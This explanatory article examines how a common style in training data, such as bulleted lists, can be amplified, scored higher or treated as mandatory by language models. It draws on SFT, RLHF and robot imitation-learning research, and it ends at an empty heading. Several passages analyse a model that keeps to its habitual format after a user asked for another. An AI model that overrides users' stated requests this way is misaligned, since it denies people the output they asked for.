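# How the most common style in training data comes to be treated as required

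## What it means for a common style to be treated as required

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on example answers and partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. Both kinds of data tend to be lopsided. There are several good ways to lay out instructions for descaling a kettle, but if most of the writers happened to favour one layout, it will appear in the examples far more often than the others, even though nobody decided it was the right one. A model trained on such data may reproduce the imbalance. It may also use the common layout nearly always, score it above equally good alternatives, or keep to it when a user has asked for something else.

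In an invented dataset of answers to how-to questions, 70% of the answers are bulleted lists and 30% are prose, and readers who compare the two forms judge them equally good. Lists are the dataset's majority style and prose is its minority style. The people or models whose answers it records are its demonstrators. The example assumes that the two forms are equally good, but with real data somebody has to show that the rarer style is a valid alternative and not a mistake. Lists are a sensible feature to watch because readers notice them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators how alike 90 pairs of answers were in form. Of the study's 25 textual measures, list use correlated most strongly with those ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.59.

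### The training stages and their formulas

Pretraining on a very large body of text comes first and produces a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated, and describes the three stages that usually follow pretraining.

People first write demonstrations, meaning answers of the kind they want from the model, and developers train the model to reproduce them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning when the examples answer instructions. Training adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

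L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here N is the number of examples, xᵢ is the i-th prompt, yᵢ is the demonstrator's answer to it, and θ is the set of the model's adjustable numbers. π_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt. A model viewed as a probability distribution over answers is called a policy. In practice the sum runs over tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds its answers. The formula has no term for the quality of an answer. If the model writes a list with probability q, the part of the loss that concerns layout is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7.

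In the second stage people compare answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the AI company Anthropic showed crowdworkers two replies at each turn of a conversation and asked them to pick the more helpful and honest one. Developers use such choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score r(x, y). The usual assumption behind the fit is the Bradley–Terry model:

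P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

P is the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ on prompt x, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If raters choose a list over prose in 60% of comparisons between otherwise similar answers, the fitted scores differ by about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every rater chooses lists 60% of the time or 60% of raters always choose lists and the rest always choose prose. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats disagreement between people as noise around one shared judgement.

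The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The aim is the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the answers y that π writes to the training prompts x. The reference policy π_ref is the model at the start of this stage, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The positive number β sets the strength of this KL penalty. (Halpern and colleagues write 1/β in its place, so in their notation a large β means a weak penalty.)

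Suppose that lists and prose get equal scores and that the SFT model uses lists 70% of the time. Raising that share to 90% would not improve the score and would add a KL penalty of about 0.12β, so the best policy keeps the 70:30 mix. In theory, then, only a difference in scores can push the share above 70% at this stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but its objective has the same kind of optimum.

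### Four grades of outcome

A style is *matched* when the model uses it about as often as the demonstrators did, for example when both use lists in roughly 70% of how-to answers. SFT is meant to produce this match, and with enough data it can get close. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four models on survey responses and on human solutions to programming problems. Some models' answers were initially less varied than the human data, and some, on the programming problems, were more varied. Further fine-tuning moved both kinds closer to the human level of variation.

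A style such as lists is *amplified* when its share of the outputs, say 90%, exceeds its share of the data. SFT can amplify lists if there are few examples and the starting model already leaned towards lists, although Skobelev and colleagues show that a small sample can also leave a model too varied. RLHF can do it if lists score even slightly higher. Amplification can also happen after training if software always picks the likelier style, which turns 70% into 100%.

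A style such as lists is *preferred* when a rater or a reward model scores it higher than equally good prose, whatever the policy currently writes. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports strong biases towards formats such as lists and bold text in human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models. In its experiments, biased examples amounting to less than 1% of the data were enough to bias a reward model significantly, so a preference for lists can arise without a 70% majority. A majority in the demonstrations creates a preference only through something else, such as raters who like what is familiar, because the Bradley–Terry formula has no term for how common a style is.

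A model treats a style as *required* when it keeps using it even though the user has asked for another, or another plainly fits better, as prose does in a letter of condolence. None of the three formulas includes an obligation, so a requirement has to arise indirectly. One possible cause is SFT data with no examples of a user asking for prose and getting it. Another is a reward model that adds more for a list than it subtracts for ignoring the request. If a list adds an extra 1.0 and ignoring the request subtracts 0.5, RLHF favours the list even when the user asked for prose.

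Real models show why frequency and requirement need separate tests. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to use flowing prose and no markdown, the light markup behind headings, bullets and bold text. Under the instruction, eleven of the twelve produced no such markup, so for essays, at least, bullets were a default that a sentence could switch off. The results for em dashes were different. When a second trial also forbade them, GPT-4.1 went from 11.5 per thousand words to 3.9, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 8.5 to none, though the two had started at fairly similar rates. Even GPT-4.1 dropped two thirds of its dashes, so "required" is a matter of degree. Freeburg attributes the differences to each company's RLHF, but this is a guess, because the study's only before-and-after comparison is of Meta's Llama 3.1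 8B, whose fine-tuning removed the few dashes that the base model had.

The grades also do not form a single scale. A model that ignored all requests about layout would match the data's 70% rate of lists, but it would also give lists to 70% of the people who asked for prose. A model that wrote only lists until someone asked for prose would amplify the style without treating it as required.

Different features of style can also move in different directions during the same training. Qiu and colleagues followed two openly documented training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and found that many differences in form between the models became pronounced during SFT. By the last stage, the models differed more in their use of headings and stock openings and closings, but less in how densely they used lists. The study compared the models with each other, so its results don't show how far either had moved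 from its own data.

### Where the imbalance comes from

A handful of people often write most of a dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports that 132 people contributed to CommonsenseQA, a collection of 11,096 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and that the five most active wrote about 70% of the questions. Those five had habits distinctive enough that a language model could identify each of them from the text alone, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) between 0.76 and 0.91.

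When a few contributors write most of the answers, the dataset can show the 70:30 split in favor of lists even if most contributors usually don't use them. Suppose that five of a hundred contributors write 60% of the answers and always use lists, while the other 95 write the remaining 40% and use lists a quarter of the time. Lists then make up 70% of the dataset (60% plus a quarter of 40%), yet the average contributor uses them in only 29% of their answers.

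Comparison data can be just as concentrated. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of their data when the team chose which workers to keep. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the busiest fifth of workers did 89% to 92% of the work in three datasets. Logs of real use are similarly skewed. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), 2% of the users who asked for fiction in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Counting only one conversation per user reduces fiction's share of the collection from 34% to 7.1%.

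Organisers can prevent a few annotators from dominating a dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a comparison dataset with 3,603 annotators, who had a median of 26 conversations each and a maximum of 249. The busiest annotator therefore supplied at most about half a percent of the conversations. It is hard to say whether commercial datasets are more like this one or CommonsenseQA. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

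Shared guidelines can tilt a dataset even when the work is spread evenly. The OpenAssistant guidelines told volunteers to format lists in markdown and keep the assistant's style consistent, and told the people ranking replies to mark down those that were hard to read for lack of formatting. One document therefore influenced both the demonstrations and the comparisons. Examples inside the instructions may matter as much as the rules. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks and found that on average 73% of the examples shown to crowdworkers shared one dominant word pattern, which then appeared in about 60% of the items they wrote. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, about 36% of the sample questions began "What is the name", compared with about 59% of the collected ones, so people had amplified the pattern before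 any model was trained on the data. In Quoref and one other dataset, the pattern was much rarer in items collected without examples, which is good evidence that the examples caused it.

Near-copies add weight to whatever they copy. Halpern and colleagues explain how this happens when a model generates the candidate answers. The model tends to repeat a few forms, so one answer appears in many paraphrases, and their number reflects sampling and filtering more than anyone's preference. Human editing has a similar effect. *Aya Dataset* (2024) describes a collection of 204,114 prompts and answers in 65 languages, in which 43,641 entries are edited versions of pairs that contributors had written for the project. The originals remain in the collection, and an edit of five characters is enough to count as a new entry. Many edits were much larger, however, since the answers in this group grew by 40%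 on average.

Cost is the remaining source. *Aya Model* (2024) calls instruction data from human annotators far more expensive to collect than the alternatives, and Kilcher and colleagues noted in 2023 that most openly available datasets consisted of instructions generated by language models. A developer who can afford 3,000 human answers in prose can cheaply add 7,000 machine-written ones in bullets, which makes lists the majority style even if no human contributor chose one.

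## Imitation learning: copying demonstrators and inferring their goals

The 70:30 split between lists and prose has a close counterpart in robotics, where some demonstrators steer left round an obstacle and others steer right. Such splits are easy to study in robots because an observer can count how often the robot goes each way. Engineers train robots from demonstrations in two main ways. In behaviour cloning, the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. Supervised fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to text. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the demonstrations to estimate a reward, which is a score that would explain why the demonstrators acted as they did, and a planner then searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Cloning can in principle preserve a 70:30 split, but inverse reinforcement learning usually turns it into a higher score for the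 more common choice.

### Rare situations and rare styles

A dataset may contain few examples of some situation, such as questions about tax among thousands about cooking, and a policy that neglects these rare situations gets them wrong. A dataset may also cover a situation well but show one style there much more often than an equally valid one. If the policy neglects the rarer style, it still does the task well, but does it the same way every time.

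Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, analyse the neglect of rare situations. They divide the demonstrator's behaviour into sub-policies, each of which applies in its own region of states, with no overlap. If a share ρᵢ of the recorded state–action pairs comes from sub-policy πᵢ, the behaviour-cloning loss is

L = Σᵢ ρᵢ Eᵢ[KL(πᵢ ‖ π_θ)]

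Eᵢ is the average over the recorded pairs in region i, and π_θ is the robot's policy. The weights ρᵢ follow from counting every recorded pair once rather than from anyone's choice.

To show what the weights do, Parekh and colleagues take a very simple policy that multiplies the state s by a single number θ and adds Gaussian noise. Each sub-policy has the same form with its own number θᵢ. The part of the loss that depends on θ is then proportional to Σᵢ ρᵢ Eᵢ[(θᵢs − θs)²]. Setting its derivative to zero, with states scaled so that s² averages 1 in every region, gives

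θ = Σᵢ ρᵢθᵢ

If θ₁ = 1 is correct for 90% of the data and θ₂ = −1 is correct for the other 10%, the policy learns 0.8, which is nearly right for the common behaviour but has the wrong sign for the rare one.

This result depends on the network having to use one number in every region. A larger network that can tell which region it is in could use θ₁ in one and θ₂ in the other, and every term of the loss would then be zero whatever the weights. The researchers give a bound for such networks. No term of the sum can exceed the total L, so the average divergence in region i is at most L/ρᵢ. A behaviour that supplies a third of the data can have an error of up to 3L, and one that supplies a seventh can have up to 7L. These are only upper limits, and how the error is actually divided between regions depends on the network and on how hard each behaviour is to learn.

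Their experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the algebra. They used CALVIN, a simulated table with a robot arm, coloured blocks, a drawer and a sliding door, and took demonstrations from a pre-trained expert policy. In the picking task, a red block lay on the left, in the middle or on the right, and the balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations for each position. Three other datasets each cut one position to nine demonstrations and raised the other two to 27, keeping the total at 63. In the opening task, a light bulb told the robot whether to open the drawer or move the door. The balanced dataset had 15 demonstrations of each action, while the unbalanced datasets had 10 of one and 20 of the other. The researchers repeated the training ten times on each dataset. In all five comparisons, the robot succeeded significantly less often at a behaviour when it had fewer demonstrations of it.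 The difference was clearest for the drawer (t = −6.66, p < 0.001) and weakest for the block in the middle (t = −2.34, p < 0.05).

Going from 21 demonstrations to nine lowers both their share and their number, so these comparisons don't show which change reduced success. In a follow-up, the researchers repeated the scarce demonstrations until the shares were equal. Success then did not differ significantly from success with the balanced data in four of the five cases. The exception was the block on the right, where a switch often obstructs the arm and extra copies did not make up for the lack of new examples. Share therefore seems to matter independently of number, at least with a few dozen demonstrations.

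The same neglect could affect the rare prompts in which a user asks a chatbot for prose. A policy that can write prose well might still follow these requests unreliably, much as a robot trained on few demonstrations of opening a drawer opens it unreliably.

### The average of two good routes

Now suppose that every driver faces the same obstacle. Passing it on the left counts as −1 and on the right as +1, the obstacle fills the space from −0.5 to 0.5, and 70% of drivers go left. Nothing in the scene predicts which side a driver will take. A policy that outputs one steering value c and trains on squared error minimises

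0.7(c + 1)² + 0.3(c − 1)²

The derivative is 2c + 0.8, which is zero at c = −0.4, inside the obstacle. Crashing there therefore has a lower training error (an average squared error of 0.84) than always passing on the left, as seven in ten drivers did (1.2).

The outcome depends on how the drivers split and which loss is used. If a share p of drivers goes left, the squared-error policy steers to 1 − 2p, so once p exceeds 75%, the average clears the obstacle and the car goes left every time. With absolute error, the best value is the median, which is −1 for any left-hand majority. If 70% of drivers go left, the car therefore always goes left, even though the calculation involves no comparison of how good the two routes are.

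Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, observed the crash in practice. They built four simulated navigation tasks with two to 16 valid routes. In all four, a policy with a single output followed the invalid average path and never succeeded. It also succeeded 0% of the time on a real surgical robot that had two ways to grasp a piece of tissue.

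Language models avoid this failure because they assign a probability to each possible next token, and no token lies halfway between a bullet and a paragraph. A steering policy can also avoid it by outputting a distribution over actions. Its loss is then smallest when that distribution matches the drivers' 70:30 split, as with lists.

### Whether generative policies keep the rarer route

Robotics researchers call each cluster of similar actions a mode, and they use the term mode collapse when a policy produces fewer modes than its demonstrators did. Diffusion and flow policies are meant to prevent this. They start from random numbers, called noise, and transform them step by step into a short plan of action, so different noise can lead to different modes. *MOSS* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfect flow policy with a deterministic transformation would keep every mode at the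 same share as in the demonstrations. If 70% of the demonstrations went left, the policy would go left with a probability of exactly 70%.

Trained networks can strongly favour one option even when their demonstrations are evenly balanced. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The block started 180 degrees away from its target, so clockwise and anticlockwise pushes were equally good, and each training batch paired every demonstration with its mirror image. Ten policies trained from different random seeds each favoured one direction, which varied with the seed and accounted for an average of 97.6% of a policy's runs. Eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 runs.

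The diffusion method itself doesn't force this outcome. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the denoising steps directly from the recorded actions, without a trained network, both directions appeared about equally often. From the same 256 draws of noise, the calculation reached 174 different recorded action sequences, while the trained networks reached 2.6 on average. The researchers attribute the difference to the random pairing of actions with noise during training. Robot actions have few dimensions, so a clockwise push with noise added can look much like an anticlockwise one. The network therefore learns a blurred response to both, and small chance differences in training then make it favour one direction.

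Their remedy matches each action with nearby noise during training and needs no labels for the directions. It cut the favoured direction's share on Push-T to 65% with no loss of performance. On two tasks with a real humanoid robot, the robot went from always using one hand to using both equally often, but success fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on the other. Each of those figures comes from a single training run.

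If a model trained on an exactly balanced dataset can develop a near-universal habit, then a model's habit is weak evidence that most of its training data showed that habit. The habit may instead come from an accident of training.

Sparse data can narrow a policy in another way. A robot's cameras almost never record exactly the same scene twice, so each observation comes with one action. Such data fit a demonstrator who mixes styles and one whose choice depends on tiny details of the scene equally well. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect in a synthetic task with four equally likely modes and 1,000 recorded pairs. When each of 1,000 observations came with one action, the policy memorised the pairs and at any given observation produced only the recorded action's mode. The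 policy spread its choices evenly over all four modes when each of ten observations came with 100 actions, and with 100,000 pairs it did so even with one action per observation.

The same researchers then simulated a robot unloading boxes from a truck. In one state where the demonstrator used four different grasps, ten samples from a conventionally trained policy all used the same grasp. A policy trained on ten recorded actions per selected state produced three of the four. Gathering the extra actions took about 30 times as much computing. The method also requires a demonstrator who can provide actions repeatedly from the same state.

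A policy that memorises in this way can still match the overall proportions in its training data. If 70% of the recorded scenes show a left turn, the policy may turn left in about 70% of scenes while always doing the same thing in any one of them. Only repeated samples from a single scene would reveal that it always takes the same route there. An instruction dataset with one answer per prompt leaves the same ambiguity, so a test of whether a model varies between lists and prose needs to ask each question many times.

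There is also a geometric limit. Datres and colleagues consider the number N of modes to which a policy gives more than some chosen probability, and prove that

N ≤ 1 + C·L/Δ

Here Δ is the smallest gap between modes, L measures how far the policy can pull nearby noise values apart, and C depends only on the chosen probability. A smooth policy (small L) must either drop modes or let some samples land in the gaps between them, where the obstacles are. In the two navigation tasks with 16 routes, a flow policy kept nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 41% of runs in one and 47% in the other. With two or four routes, it succeeded at least 99% of the time. Common training methods deliberately make networks smoother, so they may push policies towards fewer modes.

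Policies do not always collapse, though. Ma and colleagues ran an ordinary flow policy 1,000 times on a navigation task with four routes, and the 939 successful runs were split 188, 242, 267 and 242 among them. Most of these experiments used balanced modes, so there is much less evidence on uneven splits. The same team also trained policies on 10 demonstrations of one route and 90 of another. They recovered the rare route more than 90% of the time when they used labels to request it, but this does not show how often an unlabelled policy would have chosen it.

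A robot can lose a mode without performing worse, which helps explain why the loss is easy to miss. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies with single-output policies on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. The flow policies were clearly better on only a few tasks, mostly ones that need high precision. In Push-T, all the plans sampled from the flow policy at a symmetrical starting position went to the same side. Replacing each sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered the Push-T score only from 0.97 to 0.95. If the policy had been choosing between two sides, that average would have pointed between them.

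The benchmarks contain few real alternatives. Datres and colleagues estimated how many different ways the demonstrations continue from similar states. The average was between 1.0 and 1.2 for five standard simulation datasets, compared with 2.3 for their tissue-grasping data over the longer of two planning horizons. Push-T averaged almost exactly one despite its well-known symmetry, probably because the choice of direction is open in only a few of its states. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a policy has kept the rarer route.

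### From frequency to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. In its widely used maximum-entropy form, the assumption is the Boltzmann model, under which a person picks option o with probability

P(o) = exp R(o) / Σ exp R(o′)

R(o) is the reward of option o, and the sum is over every option the person had. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula from reward modelling. If 70% of drivers go left and the rest go right, then exp(R_left − R_right) = 0.7/0.3, so the reward for going left is higher than the reward for going right by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85.

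In this model, an uneven split can only come from a difference in reward. The drivers may have gone left out of habit or because they were following the car in front, but the fitted reward is higher for the left-hand route itself, which makes that route *preferred* in the sense used earlier.

The robot's behaviour depends on how it uses the reward. If it samples actions from the Boltzmann formula, it reproduces the 70:30 split. If it maximises the reward, it goes left every time, even if the reward gap is only 0.01, so a 51:49 split leads to the same behaviour as a 99:1 split.

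As with lists, the size of the gap matters when it competes with a user's request. If ignoring a passenger's request lowers the reward by 0.5, the planner still goes left when a passenger asks to go right. That requirement comes from a count of drivers who had no objection to going right. The figure of 0.85 also depends on how consistently the model assumes people pursue their goals. If the model multiplies every reward by ten before applying the formula, the fitted gap shrinks to 0.085 and the planner goes right when asked, though without a request it still always goes left.

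### How near-identical options distort the inference

The Boltzmann model comes from research on choices among a few clearly different options, but each route has countless neighbours that are almost the same. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with two equally good routes around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. The model predicts that half of people will go left. Adding two slight variations of the right-hand route lowers that prediction to a quarter, although a driver would hardly see them as new choices.

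The same arithmetic distorts the reward when it is used in reverse, to infer the reward from drivers' choices. Suppose that drivers split evenly between the sides but the model lists one left-hand option and three right-hand ones. The inferred reward for going left is then higher by ln 3, or about 1.10, because one option attracts as many drivers as the other three combined. If instead the three variants are on the left and 70% of drivers go left, the inferred advantage of the left is ln(0.7/0.3) − ln 3 ≈ −0.25, so a planner that maximises the reward always goes right, against the majority. Extra copies of a route in the list of available options lower its inferred reward, whereas extra copies in the recorded demonstrations raise it.

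Bobu and colleagues propose a correction called LESS, which divides each route's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(ξ) ∝ exp R(ξ) / D(ξ)

Here ξ is a route, and its density D(ξ) is its total similarity to all available routes. Similarity falls as routes differ more in measured features such as their distance from an obstacle. Three identical right-hand routes each have a density of three, so together they count as one option. An even split therefore gives a gap of zero.

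The researchers tested the idea on 77 online participants who chose routes across a small grid. One group saw one good route on each side, and 47.5% chose the left. The other 37 participants saw two additional routes on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

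The error in an inferred reward can be large. The first group's choices imply that the left is worse by 0.10, which is close to indifference. Applied to the second group, the Boltzmann model would estimate that the left is better by 0.73, while LESS would estimate that it is worse by 0.36, which is closer to the first group's value. The study had 37 people choosing on one small grid, so it is better evidence of the Boltzmann error than of the exact form of the correction.

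The number of similar routes also determines how much each demonstration counts. The Boltzmann model learns little from a demonstrated route with many close neighbours, because many other options would have scored about as well, and it learns a lot from a route with few. In one simulated example, demonstrations in a sparse region almost entirely overrode two from a denser one, and the inferred reward happened to be right. Bobu and colleagues point out that the model would have inferred the wrong reward with high confidence if the sparse and dense regions had been swapped. A minority style can therefore dominate the inferred reward if it is unusual enough.

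In simulations, each model inferred rewards best when the demonstrations were generated by that same model, so the case for LESS depends on whether people choose the way it assumes. The team also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. They then inferred rewards repeatedly, each time comparing the demonstration with a different random sample of possible routes. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model from a single demonstration when the samples held 100 routes or fewer, and there was no difference at 300 or 1,000. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Because the true rewards were unknown, the experiment could measure consistency but not accuracy, so it can't settle which model a developer should use for a large pooled dataset.

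### Separating the task from the strategy

Even with a perfect list of options, a single reward for all demonstrators mixes what the task demands with how most people like to do it. A natural repair is to give each demonstrator i a reward with two parts:

Rᵢ(ξ) = T(ξ) + Sᵢ(ξ)

T is a task reward that everyone shares, and Sᵢ is a strategy reward that describes person i's own way of doing the task. A planner that uses T alone should avoid the obstacle but may pass it on either side. To follow one person's style, the planner adds that person's Sᵢ to T.

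Suppose seven drivers each go left on 90% of their trips and three each go right on 90% of theirs. The reward gap between left and right is then ln 9, or about 2.20, for each of the seven and −2.20 for each of the three. Each gap is the sum of the task's preference for left and the driver's personal preference for left, and the recordings determine only that sum. Adding 1 to the task's preference and subtracting 1 from every driver's personal preference would fit the recordings equally well, so the method needs another rule to separate the two.

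The choice of rule decides whether the majority's preference affects the task reward. If the personal preferences must average zero over the ten drivers, the task reward is higher for the left by (7 × 2.20 − 3 × 2.20)/10, or 0.88, which is more than the 0.66 that comes from pooling all the trips. If they must instead average zero over the two strategies, with each strategy counted once, the task reward is equal for both sides. Crashes are still undesirable under this second rule. If every driver crashes on about one trip in a thousand, the task reward for either side is about 5.7 higher than for hitting the obstacle.

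Counting each strategy once requires knowing who made each demonstration, or at least which demonstrations belong together. It also requires several trips per driver, because pooled totals hide individual habits, as with raters. It can't remove a habit that every driver shares. If all ten drivers went left on 90% of their trips, both rules would give the task reward a preference of 2.20 for going left, whether the right-hand side was dangerous or the drivers had all learned to go left at the same driving school.

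## Instruction tuning on unevenly represented answers

In principle, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) should preserve a 70:30 split between lists and prose, but researchers disagree about whether it does. Some report that SFT makes a model's output less varied, while others find that it brings the output's variety into line with the data. Much of the disagreement arises because they compare the model with different things.

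### A measure of exaggeration

Skobelev and colleagues compare the model with the people it is supposed to imitate. They use the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If π(a) is the probability of answer a, then

C(π) = Σ π(a)²

With 70% lists and 30% prose, two answers share a layout with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The reciprocal, 1/C, is an effective number of choices, which is 2 for an even split and 1.72 for this one. The collision ratio divides the model's collision probability by the target's:

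R = C(q) / C(p)

Here q is the model's distribution and p is the target, the distribution of the demonstrators' answers. R is above 1 when the model repeats itself more than the demonstrators did, and below 1 when it is more varied. A model that writes lists 90% of the time has a collision probability of 0.82, so R is 0.82/0.58, or about 1.41.

R doesn't measure which style a model favours. If the training data were 70% lists and 30% prose, a model that wrote 30% lists and 70% prose would still have an R of exactly 1. An R near 1 is therefore evidence of copying only if each style's share also matches its share in the training data.

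Training on a limited sample gives a somewhat different model each time. Averaged over many training runs, the gap between model and target has three parts:

E[C(q)] − C(p) = variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p(a) b(a)

The bias b(a) is the model's average probability for answer a minus the target's. The variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ between runs. Neither the variance nor the squared bias can be negative, so both can only add to repetition. For example, if half the runs produce a model that writes 60% lists and half produce one that writes 80%, the average of 70% matches the target exactly, but the average collision probability is 0.60, slightly above the target's 0.58.

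The last part, the alignment term, is positive when the model's extra probability falls on answers that are already common in the data, and negative when it falls on less common ones. If every run gives 90% lists, the squared bias is 0.08 and the alignment term is 0.16, which add up to the gap of 0.24. If every run gives 60% lists, the squared bias is 0.02 and the alignment term is −0.08, which add up to −0.06, so the model is more varied than its data.

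Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the gap:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

This KL divergence is an average over the demonstrators' answers, and it equals the model's expected SFT loss minus the lowest possible loss. For a 90:10 model and 70:30 data, it is about 0.154, so the gap can be at most 0.39. The gap must shrink to zero as the expected loss approaches its minimum. The bound is weak for long answers because the divergence adds up over tokens, while the gap can never exceed 1. For a 400-token answer, the bound is informative only if the average divergence per token is below 1/400.

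### Tests against a known target

The researchers first used two invented languages in which the preceding 16 tokens determine the exact probabilities of the next one. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes. In one language, the models started from random weights. They were more varied than the language when data was scarcest, but more repetitive at most larger sizes. In the other, the models started out strongly biased towards common tokens, and after fine-tuning on 500 sequences their average R was about 4.5. The excess came mainly from differences between runs, and the alignment term was negative at that size. A model can become repetitive without exaggerating what was common in its data, as happened with the robots that pushed a block in only one direction.

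In the second experiment, four language models received a description of a demographic group and a question from one of three opinion surveys, with its answer options. Before fine-tuning, their median R ranged from 0.99 to 2.92, depending on the model and survey. After training on all the available responses, it ranged from 0.99 to 1.02. Beyond roughly 3,000 training examples, it stayed within 10% of 1 for all 12 combinations of model and survey.

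R did not always move steadily toward 1. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B started at 0.99, rose as high as 2.22 with small datasets and then came back down, so a little fine-tuning can create a narrowness that more fine-tuning removes. The shares also improved. The median total variation distance (the amount of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the human one) fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11.

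The third experiment used the human programming solutions, from a collection called CodeNet. Identical programs are too rare to count, so instead of exact matches the experiment used a similarity score based on how many edits turn one program's syntax tree into another's. The four models' median ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, two below 1 and two above, and all moved closer to 1.

These results are good evidence that SFT has no inherent bias towards the majority style, but the conditions favoured copying. A survey has many people's answers to each question, with a few fixed options, and CodeNet has many solutions to each problem, whereas an instruction dataset often has only one answer per prompt.

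### Comparisons with the model before training

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reach the opposite conclusion, that a loss of diversity is an inherent feature of ordinary SFT. They fine-tuned six general-purpose models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers, and measured how much wording answers to the same prompt shared, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap rose for all six models on a set of short instructions, in one case from 12.7 to 44.5, and for five of them on story prompts.

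However, they compared the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning, not with the answers in Alpaca. A model that has not learned to follow instructions may owe some of its variety to incoherent or irrelevant text. If the Alpaca answers were less varied than that model's output, even a model that reproduced them perfectly would appear to have lost variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute part of the narrowing to neglect of rare patterns, citing the greater variety they got from losses that give more weight to poorly predicted tokens. But such losses tend to spread out a model's predictions whether or not ordinary training neglected anything.

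The contents of the data seem to matter more than the use of SFT itself. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three training routes from the same Olmo 3 base model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

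| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model learned from the reasoning and answers of only two teacher models, and it lost most of its diversity during SFT. The Instruct model started from the Think model after that stage and was trained further on answers from a wider range of sources. Its own SFT stage therefore raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%, and it lost the most diversity during DPO. These results come from one model family and don't show how other developers' models behave.

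SFT reduced the diversity of the model's outputs when the data came from two teachers and increased it again when the data came from more sources. This would be expected if SFT moves a model's diversity towards that of its data, whether the model starts out more or less varied. The evidence is indirect, because Karouzos and colleagues did not measure how varied the datasets were, and the datasets also differed in other ways. RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity, but its variants solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think.

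Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on a programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions, which is closer to choosing between lists and prose.

### Rare patterns that take over

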